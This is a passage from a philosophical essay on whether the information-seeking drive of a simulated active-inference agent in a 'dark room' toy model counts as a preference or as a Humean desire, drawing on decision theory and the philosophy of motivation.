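*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes the approach as keeping the objective and changing the model, and extends it to agents that are still learning how their world works. One of its epistemic priors assigns higher probability to hidden states with less uncertain outcomes. In the dark room, this prior would make being under the dim lamp 1.44 times as probable as being under the random one, because the dim lamp is less ambiguous by 0.368 nats. Another prior assigns higher probability to combinations of state and outcome that would teach the agent more about its model's parameters, so the agent in effect expects to be in situations where it will learn.

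This result answers part of the objection. Millidge and colleagues showed that projecting variational free energy into the future doesn't produce curiosity, and the newer papers show that variational free energy can produce it with the right priors. But the theorists chose these priors to yield the terms of expected free energy, not to describe how the ball or the lamp works. Without them, the agent would still update its beliefs correctly about everything it saw.

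*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) shows that expected free energy is not a proper variational free energy, because it averages over future outcomes but leaves them out of the belief distribution it evaluates. Including them fixes this, but adds uncertainty that exactly cancels the ambiguity term, so the agent loses its reason to favour the dim lamp over the random one. The paper recovers expected free energy by putting constraints on a Bethe free energy. Van de Laar and colleagues also added a constraint to a Bethe free energy, but their agent ignored the useless cue, so the choice of constraint matters too.

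### If the drive is a design choice

The drive comes from the objective, or from priors and constraints that have the same effect. An agent can form good beliefs from whatever it happens to see without having any tendency to look for more. The simulations without preferences show what an agent does when its objective contains only information gain, but they can't show that every agent that minimises free energy would do the same.

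Millidge and colleagues hope that a better theory might derive exploration from the pursuit of reward, by modelling how information gained now will help an agent later. Such a theory would explain why an agent visits a useful cue. It would not explain the case of the ball in the dark room, because an agent with flat preferences has no later reward that the information could help it obtain.

Because someone chose the objective, we can't settle what the drive is by calling it a by-product of inference. The drive could still be real and affect what the agent does, just as a preference for red can explain an agent's behaviour even though a designer chose to give it that preference. A Humean may suspect that the rule of choice is itself a desire. The epistemic priors give this suspicion some support, since theorists add them to the model in the same way as the agent's preferences.

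Which objective best describes people and other animals is partly an empirical question. An animal that regularly made a small sacrifice to see a cue it could never use would behave more like the expected-free-energy agent than like van de Laar's second agent. If it made an equal sacrifice for a signal it knew to be random, FEEF would describe it better.

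## Is the drive a preference for information under another name?

If an animal regularly gave up a little food to see a cue it could never use, most economists would say that it preferred having the information. On the revealed-preference view, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, an agent prefers one option to another if it regularly chooses the first when it could have had the second. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so it applies as easily to a simulated agent as to a shopper.

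### What the agent's choices reveal

Suppose the agent in the dark room can choose between two lamps and still values all outcomes equally. One lamp shows the ball's true colour 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time. The better lamp offers 0.368 nats of information and the worse one 0.082, so at a precision of 4 the agent picks the better lamp about 76% of the time. With more lamps, its choices would still form a consistent ranking, because they all follow one score. If it usually picks lamp A over B, and B over C, it will usually pick A over C. Economists look for this kind of consistency before they attribute a preference to anyone.

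They also look at what an agent will give up. We can test this by giving the agent a liking for darkness, which it must act against to look at the dim lamp. It tends to look if that liking is no stronger than 0.368 nats. At 0.2 nats, it tends to look once and then stop, because a second look is worth only 0.146 nats. At 0.1 nats, it tends to look twice, and to stop there if the two looks agree. The agent looks more when it has to give up less for each look, as a shopper buys more apples when they are cheaper.

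The philosopher David Spurrett recommends a similar test for human motives in a commentary on *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025). He argues that all motives compete for the same joints and muscles, so anyone who proposes a new one should explain how it competes with the others. Researchers who study how the brain values things therefore measure, for example, how much money people will give up for a drink or pain relief. Information gain does well on this test because the agent adds it to its preferences in the same units.

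However, these trade-offs come from an agent whose preferences aren't flat. If they were flat, every policy would have the same pragmatic value, and the agent would have nothing to give up for information. Economists normally hold an agent's tastes fixed and vary the prices, whereas here we have changed the tastes. Comparing the two agents is still reasonable because they use the same scoring rule, but when preferences are flat, we can observe only how the agent ranks its lamps.

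That ranking shows that the agent has no hidden preference for one of its outcomes. Before it looks, the agent expects the dim lamp and the randomly glowing lamp each to show red half the time and blue half the time. The two lamps would therefore have the same expected utility whatever utilities we gave to red, blue and darkness, yet the agent favours the dim one. If it has a preference, it must be for something other than what it sees.

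### Economic theories of useless information

Economists have theories about people who want information they can't use. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, consider people who care about when they find out the result of a lottery. They prove that a single utility function over payoffs can't represent such choices in general, and they give axioms for a representation that can.

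For example, suppose a lottery pays a prize next month, and I can have the draw tonight or in three weeks. I can't do anything with the news before the prize is paid. The prize is worth 1, no prize is worth 0, and the chances are even. I value a prospect by squaring its expected worth. If the draw is in three weeks, my prospect tonight is worth 0.5 squared, or 0.25. If the draw is tonight, my prospect will be worth either 1 or 0 afterwards, which is 0.5 on average, so I should have the draw tonight. If I took the square root instead of the square, I would rather wait.

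This is a precedent for preferences that go beyond payoffs, but it doesn't apply to the ball in the dark room. Someone with these preferences wants to know early what she will get. If winning and losing were both worth 1, both versions of the lottery would be worth 1 and she wouldn't care when the draw took place. The agent with flat preferences gets the same value whichever colour it sees, so a preference about timing gives it no reason to look.

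*Information Gaps* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2018) is a closer match. In its theory, a person's utility depends on her material payoffs, her beliefs, and how much attention she pays to those beliefs. An information gap is a specific question that she knows she can't answer. She can prefer to fill the gap even if the answer won't affect her material payoffs.

Wei's active sensing agents have a simple utility function of this kind, since they value a belief more when its entropy is lower. The dim lamp lowers expected entropy by 0.368 nats, so an ordinary utility maximiser that valued certainty would make the same choices about the lamp as the active inference agent.

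The two agents would still treat the coin differently, because only the active inference agent has a reason to toss it when it already knows which face is up. So if that agent has a preference, it is for gaining information rather than already having it.

Human curiosity is also more selective. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for wanting information besides its use in decisions. One is curiosity about questions that have caught a person's attention. The other is motivated attention, a desire to dwell on good news and ignore bad news, which can lead people to avoid information.

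An agent with flat preferences has no bad news to avoid, and its expected information gain is never negative. It also doesn't find some questions more interesting than others. Suppose a dial in the room shows, with 90% reliability, whether the number of dust specks on a shelf is odd or even. If the agent's model includes this as a hidden state and gives both answers equal probability, the agent will be as willing to read the dial as to look at the ball. If the designer leaves the dust out of the model, the agent will have no drive to read the dial. The designer's list of hidden states therefore determines what the agent seeks information about, as attention does in a person.

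### A flat distribution as a target

Another argument is that the flat distribution is itself a preference. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, separates two distributions that earlier papers often treated as one. The forecast distribution describes what the agent predicts will happen under a policy, and the target distribution describes the states and observations that the agent "wants to reach". An agent that minimises risk picks policies that bring the forecast closer to the target.

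If we take this language literally, an agent with flat preferences wants to see darkness, red and blue a third of the time each, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between tea, coffee and juice can drink tea every day without missing anything. But if an agent's target gives a third to each drink, having only tea is as far from that target as possible. The agent that stays in the dark is equally far from its target, with a risk of 1.099 nats, the highest value possible with three outcomes.

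We can also describe the target by how often the lamp is on. Two of the three outcomes require light, so an agent that saw each outcome a third of the time would have to keep the lamp on two thirds of the time. Indifference between outcomes is therefore equivalent to a two-to-one preference for having the lamp on.

A target can also be impossible to reach. Champion and colleagues show that if the target uses the same link between states and outcomes as the agent's model, only some distributions over outcomes can serve as targets. With the dim lamp, for example, an agent couldn't have a target of seeing red 95% of the time, because even a red ball looks red only 90% of the time. The same restriction can rule out a flat target, even though an agent can always be indifferent between outcomes. Suppose the lamp could also flash green, but never with a probability above 1%. A flat distribution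 over the four outcomes would require green 25% of the time, which no mixture of states could produce.

So in this form of the score, a flat distribution does pull the agent towards variety, but the agent can still choose a less varied option that gives it more information. Suppose a version of the dim lamp has a loose wire and fails to light a third of the time. The agent predicts darkness, red and blue with a probability of one third each, which matches its target exactly, so the lamp's risk is zero. But this lamp gives only 0.245 nats of information, two thirds as much as the ordinary dim lamp, so its ambiguity and its score are both 0.853. The ordinary dim lamp misses the target by 0.405 nats, but the agent chooses it because its score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.731.

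Someone who says this agent loves variety therefore has to add that it dislikes ambiguity, just strongly enough to turn the whole score into information gain. Without that addition, the target alone predicts the wrong lamp. With it, the description predicts the same choices as the simpler one, that the agent seeks information, so we can't use the agent's behaviour to decide between them.

### How the designer lists the outcomes

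Before making an agent's preferences flat, a designer has to decide what counts as one outcome, and that decision can reverse what the supposedly indifferent agent does. Torresan and colleagues complain that active inference researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution.

So far the list has been darkness, red and blue. A designer might instead reason that the agent will see either darkness or light, and make it indifferent between those two. Darkness then gets a probability of one half, and the designer splits the other half evenly between red and blue, giving each one quarter.

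If the agent stays in the dark, its score is −ln ½, or 0.693. With the dim lamp on, it sees a colour with a preference of one quarter, which contributes −ln ¼, or 1.386. Subtracting the information gain of 0.368 leaves a score of 1.018. Staying in the dark now has the lower score, so the agent chooses the lamp only 42% of the time at a precision of 1 and 21% at a precision of 4.

The table gives the scores in nats for three lists and also includes a perfect lamp, which always shows the true colour. In the last row, the designer makes the agent indifferent between seeing red and seeing anything else.

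| What the designer treats as equal | Preference for darkness, red, blue | Stay in the dark | Dim lamp | Perfect lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness, red and blue | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.731 | 0.405 |
| Darkness and light | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.693 | 1.018 | 0.693 |
| Red and anything else | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.386 | 0.672 | 0.347 |

In the middle row, the agent prefers darkness two to one over each colour, the same preference that resulted from making it indifferent between hidden states. That preference counts for as much as the information a perfect lamp would give the agent about the ball, so a lamp can at best tie with darkness.

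The information gain is the same in all three rows (0.368 nats for the dim lamp), and only the preferences change. An agent that is indifferent among the outcomes on one list may have strong preferences among those on another, so "no preferences" means little until we know which outcomes the designer has listed. The argument therefore doesn't show that the agent has a hidden preference for information.

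One answer is to use the finest list, with a separate entry for everything the agent's senses can tell apart. Suppose the lamp's light can also be steady or flickering, at random, and the designer gives each of the five resulting outcomes a probability of one fifth. The number of equally good outcomes cancels out, as before, so the extra distinction doesn't affect the choice. A problem arises only if the designer gives equal probabilities to the entries in a coarse list and then divides those entries up.

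Starting from utilities instead of probabilities also helps. If darkness and light both have a utility of zero, then red light and blue light can each be given a utility of zero too, and a softmax over darkness, red light and blue light gives each a probability of one third. When the designer splits an outcome, its utility can be copied to each part, whereas its probability has to be divided because probabilities must sum to one. Setting the preference term to zero, as Sajid and colleagues do, avoids the problem because the designer never has to spread probability over a list of outcomes. But this also leaves no target, so the argument that the agent wants variety no longer applies.

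### Preferences for outcomes and preferences for learning

Someone who thinks the agent has no preferences can reply that in active inference, preferences range over outcomes, whereas information gain concerns changes in belief. This difference is substantive. Suppose the agent has seen red once and is 90% sure that the ball is red. If it looks again and sees red, its belief will move by 0.066 nats. If it sees blue, its belief will move by 0.511 nats. An observer who interpreted these numbers as preferences for colours would have to conclude that the agent now values blue much more than red. If the agent had first seen blue, the observer would have to conclude the opposite, but a preference for a colour doesn't normally reverse whenever the evidence does.

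But the agent's attitude to learning is stable, since it values a nat of information as much after the first glimpse as before. The reply shows that the agent has no preference between its listed outcomes, which nobody disputed. It rules out a preference for learning only if preferences must be about outcomes, and economists dropped that restriction decades ago.

A more serious worry is that the revealed-preference view makes preferences too easy to have. We could say that a stone prefers low ground because it rolls downhill, but this wouldn't help us understand stones. If any regular behaviour reveals a preference, it is no surprise that the agent has one.

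The comparison is unfair, because "it prefers information" rules out many behaviours. An agent with this preference will ignore the random lamp, choose the ordinary lamp over the one with the loose wire, and lose interest as it becomes more certain. A learner rewarded for prediction error won't ignore the random lamp, and an empowerment maximiser won't lose interest as it becomes more certain. But the description doesn't explain how the agent does these things, because it only gives the name "preference" to the largest remaining term in a formula we already had.

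### Opening the black box

Psychologists have a similar dispute about human motives. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Murayama and Jach criticise explanations that cite broad motives such as a "need for competence". For example, people are said to explore because they have a basic need to master their surroundings. Murayama and Jach accept that such explanations can make useful predictions, but they object that the motive is a black box, because nobody says what it is or how it produces the behaviour.

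They propose to look at the underlying processes instead, and their main example is a model in which information is an intrinsic reward. The agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer if the estimate is high enough. Finding the answer is rewarding, which makes the agent value similar information more. The answer also reveals new gaps, so the agent keeps looking. An observer would say that the agent has a need for competence, although no part of the model represents one.

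This account seems to replace one motive with another. Murayama and Jach concede that their model could be said to contain a motivation to seek rewarding information, and say they don't want to eliminate motives from psychology. They expect motives to become narrower as researchers look at simpler processes, until the word "motive" no longer seems to fit. For example, I turn to look when something suddenly appears at the edge of my vision, but few psychologists would posit a motive for turning.

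In one of the commentaries, Lieke van Lieshout, Zhaoqi Zhang, Karl Friston and Harold Bekkering argue that active inference could replace the idea of information as a reward, or at least develop it. They object that an agent's preferences cover every aspect of its experience and don't reduce to a reward function. They contrast this with expected utility theory, which they describe as aiming at one kind of outcome, such as money. That description is too narrow, since a utility function can rank any outcomes. Their own account also divides expected free energy into extrinsic and intrinsic value, and the intrinsic part is information gain, so the agent still values information even though they don't call it a reward.

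Murayama and Jach reply that the two approaches are compatible, but they find it hard to see how a person with so much experience to draw on could calculate her expected information gain at every moment. She may rely on rules of thumb instead. An agent with one ball and one lamp doesn't have this problem, but if Murayama and Jach are right, the formula may describe what people's curiosity achieves without describing how it works.

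Another commentator, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, argues that a motive can be a real cause even after we know the processes behind it. He compares water, which chemists can make precise generalisations about, with air, which is too mixed for that. By this comparison, curiosity in general looks more like air, because some of the "curious" agents described earlier ignore noise while others keep watching it. Information gain is more like water, because we can predict exactly how an agent that seeks it will rank a set of lamps.

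Murayama and Jach answer that broad motives are useful fictions, like the equator or the average person, and that only the underlying processes directly cause behaviour. They doubt that experiments can show otherwise, because it is hard to know whether an experimenter has changed a loosely defined motive or something else. This is easy to check in a simulated agent. If a programmer deletes the information-gain term from an agent with flat preferences, the agent stops favouring the lamp. By this test, the drive is one of the underlying processes that cause the agent's behaviour.

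However, the programmer could have written the same agent with risk and ambiguity. That program would never calculate information gain, so it would have no such term to delete. Deleting ambiguity would leave an agent that chose the random lamp as readily as the dim one, and deleting risk would leave one that stayed in the dark. The first agent computes information gain and acts on it. In the second, information gain seems closer to the need for competence, a pattern that an observer can see in the behaviour but that no single part of the mechanism represents. The two agents make identical choices, so on the revealed-preference view they have the same preference for information. Anyone who thinks that a goal has to be represented inside the agent may have to say that only the first agent has that preference.

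## Does the drive count as a desire under the Humean theory?

A Humean who sees the agent switch on the lamp will say that it must want something, even though its preferences are flat. Junker and colleagues argue that active inference agents can have desires, and that their preferred outcomes serve as those desires. The argument works well for an agent that likes red, but it is hard to apply to one that acts without any preferred outcomes.

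### Predicting a goal and choosing a policy

Junker and colleagues divide predictive processing into two theories. In optimistic predictive processing, which includes the view that Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend, a hungry animal firmly predicts a full stomach and eats to make the prediction true. Similarly, to raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. This theory has no place for desires as a separate kind of state, because everything in it is a prediction.

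In preference predictive processing, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent scores its policies by expected free energy. An animal can believe that its stomach is empty, prefer it to be full, and choose a policy that is likely to fill it.

Many predictive theorists hold that a creature perceives whatever its best hypothesis predicts. In a note in *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein objects that a creature that moves by predicting its goal would then have to hallucinate the goal first, which Klein calls absurd. Klein also asks why an agent would act on a failed prediction instead of revising it.

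The problem is worse for the optimistic theory when the agent is seeking information. Suppose the agent in the dark room could reach the lamp only by predicting the sight of the ball. It would have to predict a colour without knowing which one was right. If it stubbornly predicted red and the ball was blue, then once the lamp was on it would have an error that it could remove only by painting the ball. Some theorists have proposed stubborn expectations about satisfying one's curiosity, which would avoid the choice of colour. But finding out is not a sensation, so to expect it, the agent has to compare what it knows now with what it would know later. Expected free energy supplies that comparison.

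### Two tests for a desire

Junker and colleagues give two reasons for calling preferred outcomes desires. One is guidance: the agent measures its policies against its preferred outcomes when it chooses. The other is independence: the preferred outcomes don't depend on the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, and if they change, they change by a separate rule. A typical program keeps those beliefs in two tables, which it updates from experience, and the preferences in a table of their own. This is how their agent in blue surroundings can go on preferring red. (Independence fails if the agent learns its preferences by counting outcomes, as the spaghetti eater did.)

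One difficulty is that active inference theorists call preferences beliefs. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here means only a probability distribution. How the rest of the program uses the distribution determines whether the agent changes it to fit the world or changes the world to fit it.

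Information gain passes the guidance test because nothing else ranks the policies when preferences are flat. But it fails the independence test. Two agents with the same model and the same beliefs about the ball must expect the same information from the lamp, though their preferences about what they see can differ completely. After the agent first sees red, the gain it expects from another look falls from 0.368 nats to 0.146 only because its belief about the ball has changed.

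It follows from Junker and colleagues' tests that the agent is acting on something other than a desire, although they don't draw this conclusion. Some of their other remarks support it. They say that an agent without preferred outcomes will choose the policy that reduces the most uncertainty. They also attribute the agent's assessment of uncertainty to a belief about what it will observe, and its assessment of risk to a belief together with a desire. (They call this uncertainty ambiguity, but describe it as the uncertainty that a policy will reduce, which fits information gain better. Ambiguity in the usual sense is zero in the dark, so an agent that minimised only that would leave the lamp off.) Without preferred outcomes, the agent would have to be motivated by belief alone, which the Humean theory rules out.

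This doesn't refute their main claim that active inference is consistent with the Humean theory because it can represent desires. But it suggests that an active inference agent can act without having any desires.

Calling the flat distribution itself a desire for variety doesn't help. Such a desire would pass both tests, but it would make the agent as keen on the random lamp as on the dim one.

A more promising comparison is with pragmatic value, which also changes with the agent's beliefs. For the agent that gives red a preference of 0.8, and blue and darkness 0.1 each, the dim lamp has 1.04 nats more pragmatic value than the dark when the ball is equally likely to be either colour. The difference rises to 1.71 nats when the agent is 90% sure that the ball is red. The agent's liking for red stays the same and combines with its beliefs to make the lamp more or less attractive, so nobody would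 take the change to show that the agent doesn't like red.

Information has a similar constant, a weight w for how much a nat of information counts relative to a nat of log preference. The standard formula sets w to one, and nothing the agent observes can change it. The weight affects what the agent chooses, and it is independent of the agent's beliefs only because the agent never updates it. So if the drive is a desire, w is the better candidate for that desire, and information gain measures how far a particular lamp would satisfy it.

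### A standing disposition to find out

Michael Smith's account of desire in his 1987 paper "The Humean Theory of Motivation" makes it easy for the drive to qualify. On his explanation of direction of fit, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when someone perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that it be so tends to survive and dispose her to make it so. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, for Smith, the functional role of a desire is a bundle of such dispositions. On this account, an agent can have a desire whether or not it stores that desire in a table.

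The agent has a disposition of this kind. While it doesn't know the colour, it tends to look, using whatever means it has, whether the dim lamp, a better lamp, or both in turn. Its uncertainty doesn't remove this tendency the way a contrary perception would remove a belief. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that a goal is something the world must fit, and that only desires have that direction of fit. On this argument, the agent desires to find out the colour.

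The argument also helps with the puzzle about direction of fit. The agent turns on the lamp to bring its belief into line with the ball, which seems the wrong way round for a desire. But the agent's own knowledge is part of the world. Someone who wants to know the time can satisfy her desire by changing what she believes, and it is still a desire, because she is changing her state of knowledge to fit it. (The agent's desire would be to learn, not to have knowledge, since it would toss a coin again after seeing how it had landed.)

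However, Smith's definition of desire is broad. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivational mental state. If someone objects that hopes and wishes also have the right direction of fit, Smith replaces "desire" with Davidson's broader term "pro-attitude". Under a definition this broad, "the agent wants to learn" may add little to "the agent tends to choose informative policies". Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled it for the Humeans.

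Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, uses "desire" more strictly. He says that motivation underlies all behaviour, but that desire is only the motivation behind deliberate, conscious and emotionally charged decisions. Bacteria swim in response to chemicals without desiring to, because signals from their receptors pass directly to the molecular motor that propels the cell. On this usage, the agent in the dark room could be motivated without desiring anything, provided that motivation doesn't require feeling.

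Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022; not Michael Smith) hold that active inference is compatible with everyday talk of desires. According to Junker and colleagues, the three identify some of the terms in expected free energy with desires that have a world-to-mind direction of fit. Krupnik adds that, on their view, the more confident an agent is that an action will lead to a preferred state, the more likely it is to take that action, and the precision of this belief can represent the strength of the desire. Raising the precision of the agent with flat preferences from 1 to 4 raises its probability of choosing the dim lamp from 59% to 81%, as if its desire had become stronger, but it has no preferred state for the desire to be about.

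### Motivation by belief alone

An anti-Humean can point out that the agent's beliefs explain every change in its behaviour. The agent looks when it is unsure, looks again if the answer surprises it, and loses interest once it is nearly certain. The weight w stays at one throughout. When we explain why a match lit, we usually mention that someone struck it, not that there was oxygen in the room. An anti-Humean can treat w like the oxygen, as a condition that must hold for beliefs to motivate.

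This works less well when we compare different agents. The utility maximiser with constant utility may have exactly the same beliefs about the ball and the lamp but be indifferent to whether it looks, so beliefs can't explain the difference. Similarly, if a match lights in one room and an identical match fails to light in another, we would mention the oxygen.

The agent also doesn't fit a common anti-Humean model of how beliefs motivate. Some philosophers posit "besires", states that aim both to match the world and to make the world match them. The agent's belief about the ball, which is evenly split between red and blue, is not a besire, because the agent doesn't try to make the ball match it. The agent acts to replace the belief with a better one.

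In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark offers a different way to do without separate desires, arguing that a single construct can play the role of both belief and desire. He treats desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which bring about actions. Junker and colleagues explain that these predictions are about what the agent would observe if it acted. The agent predicts that it is already in the desired state, which produces an error, and it acts to remove the error. The more precise the prediction is relative to the others, the more strongly it motivates the agent.

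One could describe the agent in the dark room in a similar way. Active inference theorists treat the probability of a policy as the agent's belief about what it will do, so at a precision of 4 the agent is 81% sure it will switch on the lamp. It goes to the lamp because it expects to go there, and the expectation needn't specify a colour.

But the agent works out this expectation from its policies' scores, not from a record of its past behavior. Its confidence that it will look comes from w and the expected information gain. If w were zero, the agent would have the same beliefs about the ball but would expect to look only half the time. Calling the expectation a belief therefore doesn't show that belief alone motivates the agent, because the expectation already reflects how much getting information matters to it. Clark could accept this, since he denies only that the two roles require two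 kinds of state, but a Humean will reply that the distinction between belief and desire is a distinction between those roles.

Junker and colleagues add that predictions alone can't explain how an agent chooses between two equally good and equally probable options, like the donkey between two bales of hay. Some philosophers think such an agent needs an intention as well as beliefs and desires. If the dark room had two identical lamps, the program would choose between them at random. The agent would reach a lamp, but a random draw, not a prediction, would determine which one.

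Some defenders of the free energy principle go further than Clark and deny that there are any desires, goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on how we read the principle. If it means only that we can describe every self-organising system as if it minimised free energy, the system's mechanisms could still include desires. With a simulated agent, we can read the program to see which mechanisms it uses.

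The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory holds that reasoning can change a desire only if there is a desire among its premises. The agent's interest in a second look falls when it updates its belief about the ball. If w counts as a desire, this is ordinary reasoning about means, like losing interest in a shop on learning that it has run out of bread. If w doesn't count, a change in belief alone changes the agent's motivation. Sinhababu would then have to say that the agent isn't really reasoning or isn't really motivated, or accept the agent as a counterexample to his theory.

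### A desire we ascribe because the agent acts

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel agreed that whoever pursues a goal has a desire for it, but denied that this desire must help explain the pursuit. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over us. Others are "motivated", meaning that we arrive at them by deliberation. Suppose I go shopping today because I will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. I do want to avoid that hunger, but for Nagel this just follows from the fact that the thought of it moved me. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of my being moved, and needn't be one of the causes.

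In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden traces this passage's influence. Philippa Foot thought that "desire" in such cases indicates only the direction in which someone is motivated. John McDowell called the desire "simply consequential" on our taking the person to act for the reason we gave. Jonathan Dancy extended the idea to all desires, including those Nagel had accepted as causes.

If the agent switched on the lamp because doing so would reduce its uncertainty, it follows that the agent wanted to reduce its uncertainty. On Nagel's view, saying that the agent had this desire may add nothing to the original explanation. This would explain why the desire is so hard to find in the preference distribution.

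Pigden thinks the argument is bad. He says it defeats at most one weak argument for the Humean theory, and only if our ordinary notion of desire is not causal. If the notion is causal, the fact that an explanation implies a desire doesn't mean the desire causes nothing. For example, if I have sunburn, it follows logically that I have been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn.

Deleting the information-gain term from the simulated agent is equivalent to setting w to zero without changing the agent's beliefs, and the agent then stops favouring the lamp. So something besides its beliefs about the ball and the lamp causally affects what it does, and it is at least reasonable to describe this as wanting to learn.

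Nagel could still deny that the extra cause is a desire. He thought practical reasoning has its own principles, which do for desire what the principles of inference do for belief. According to Pigden, he wanted altruism to be a requirement of reason, so that a callous person would be making some kind of mistake. But the utility maximiser that ignores the lamp isn't making a mistake, because it updates its beliefs correctly and chooses an act with the highest expected utility. So if a principle moves the curious agent, not every rational agent has to follow it, which makes the drive more like a taste for ice cream than like Nagel's concern for the future.

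### A rule instead of a state

Every agent needs some way to get from its mental states to an action, and this can't always be another mental state. Lewis Carroll made the corresponding point about inference in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still won't accept the conclusion, and it can keep refusing however many premises Achilles adds. Philosophers usually conclude that a reasoner must follow a rule of inference, not merely believe that the rule is correct.

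The same regress arises for action. Suppose we add a desire to learn to the agent's belief that the lamp would be informative. The belief and desire still have to lead the agent to use the switch. If that took a further desire, to do whatever satisfies its desires, the agent would need yet another desire to act on that one, and so on. At some point the agent must just follow a rule. This fits Sinhababu's theory well, because he holds that action requires no mental states besides a desire and a means-end belief, so whatever joins the two can't be another mental state.

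Someone who denies that the drive is a desire can argue that, if the agent has to follow some rule anyway, the rule might be to choose informative policies. The agent would then go straight from beliefs to action, without a desire. Similarly, we don't say that the agent wants to obey Bayes' rule just because it follows that rule when it updates its beliefs.

But a programmer can turn any desire into a rule in this way. The agent that likes red favours it over blue or darkness by 2.08 nats. The programmer could delete the table of preferences and write the 2.08 nats into the scoring rule instead. The agent would still make the same choices, and it would be strange to say that it had stopped liking red.

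A programmer can also take the drive out of the rule by storing w as a number. The same program can then run several agents with flat preferences and identical beliefs that differ only in w. At a precision of 4, an agent chooses the dim lamp 81% of the time when w is 1, 50% when w is 0, and 19% when w is −1, which penalizes learning. Researchers do something similar when they add epistemic priors to an agent's model, since this puts the drive alongside the preferences.

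The rule these agents share, to favour policies with low scores, is a good example of what Carroll's regress requires. But the regress doesn't show that w must be part of that rule. Among agents with the same beliefs and rule, w explains why some look and others don't, which is the role Humeans give to desires. On a dispositional account like Smith's, it makes no difference whether the programmer stores w as a number or omits it when it equals one. A Humean who thinks a desire must be a distinct state will have to read the program, and may find a desire in one version and only a rule in another that behaves identically.

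### Can any values go with any credences?

Humeans also hold that what someone wants doesn't follow from what she believes. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1996 that "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. He was arguing against the Desire-as-Belief thesis, the view that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good.

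An example shows how Lewis's argument works. Suppose I think there is an even chance that I will look at the ball and, independently, an even chance that looking is good. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of one quarter. Now I learn that I will look, or looking is good, or both. Three combinations remain, each with a probability of one third. Looking is good in two of them, so according to the thesis I should desire to look to degree two thirds. If I then learn that I will look, two combinations remain, and looking is good in one of them, so my desire should fall to one half. Lewis assumed that merely learning that something is true shouldn't change how much one desires it, a condition called Invariance, so he rejected the thesis.

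This argument is open to question because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard version of the decision theory that Lewis assumed. Without assuming Invariance, the paper still refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

The agent in the dark room is not an example of desire as belief, because its model covers the ball and the lamp but not whether learning is good.

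In the chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein uses Lewis's claim against predictive processing. As Junker and colleagues report the argument, a prediction can make an agent act only if the agent holds on to it despite contrary evidence. Otherwise, someone who had been thirsty for a long time could just stop predicting that she drinks when she is thirsty. But she also has to be able to give up this prediction if she learns that the water is contaminated. She could add an exception for contaminated water, but she would need a vast number of exceptions to cover every situation she might meet. The Humean explanation is simpler. When the thirsty person learns that the water is contaminated, she comes to prefer a bottled drink to tap water, and her other beliefs can stay as they were.

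An epistemic drive that the agent can't alter seems to face the same problem. Suppose the dim lamp gives off an unpleasant smell. An agent with flat preferences can learn about the smell, but it can't come to dislike it. If the agent can acquire a dislike of the smell, it will tend to leave the lamp off once that dislike outweighs 0.368 nats of information. It doesn't have to become less curious, and it would still use a lamp that didn't smell. So Klein's challenge calls for preferences that can change, but the drive can stay fixed.

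Unlike a person, the agent can't decide by itself that something isn't worth knowing. Someone may lose interest in the number of dust specks on a shelf without finding out whether it is odd or even. But if the agent's model includes the dust, the agent will want to read the dial for as long as it is uncertain, unless reading it carries a penalty. Its designer can end this by removing the dust from the model or lowering w, but the agent can't do either. This makes its curiosity more rigid than ours, but doesn't disqualify it as a desire. Junker and colleagues mention that some human preferences are hard-wired too, such as an aversion to pain.

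The drive is consistent with Lewis's claim, even though the agent's beliefs determine exactly how much it values each lamp once we have made its preferences flat and set w to one. Likewise, if someone cares only about water, her beliefs about where it is determine how much she values each path. Lewis's claim allows this because it is about which combinations of values and credences are possible, and doesn't require that anyone be able to change her values at will. An epistemic drive would violate the claim only if some beliefs about the ball made it impossible for any agent to be indifferent to finding out its colour. But the utility maximiser with constant utility can have any of those beliefs without caring whether the lamp is on.

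## Does motivation require feeling, bodily need or learning from reward?

The agent's drive most easily counts as a desire if a desire requires only a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely held theory. In its example, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get it, and her good feelings about tea are only associated effects. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) describes two rival theories, one that makes pleasure the essence of desire and one that ties desire to learning from reward. Some active inference theorists also tie motivation to a living body's need to stay alive. The agent in the dark room has no body, receives no rewards and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing.

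### Built-in expectations of staying alive

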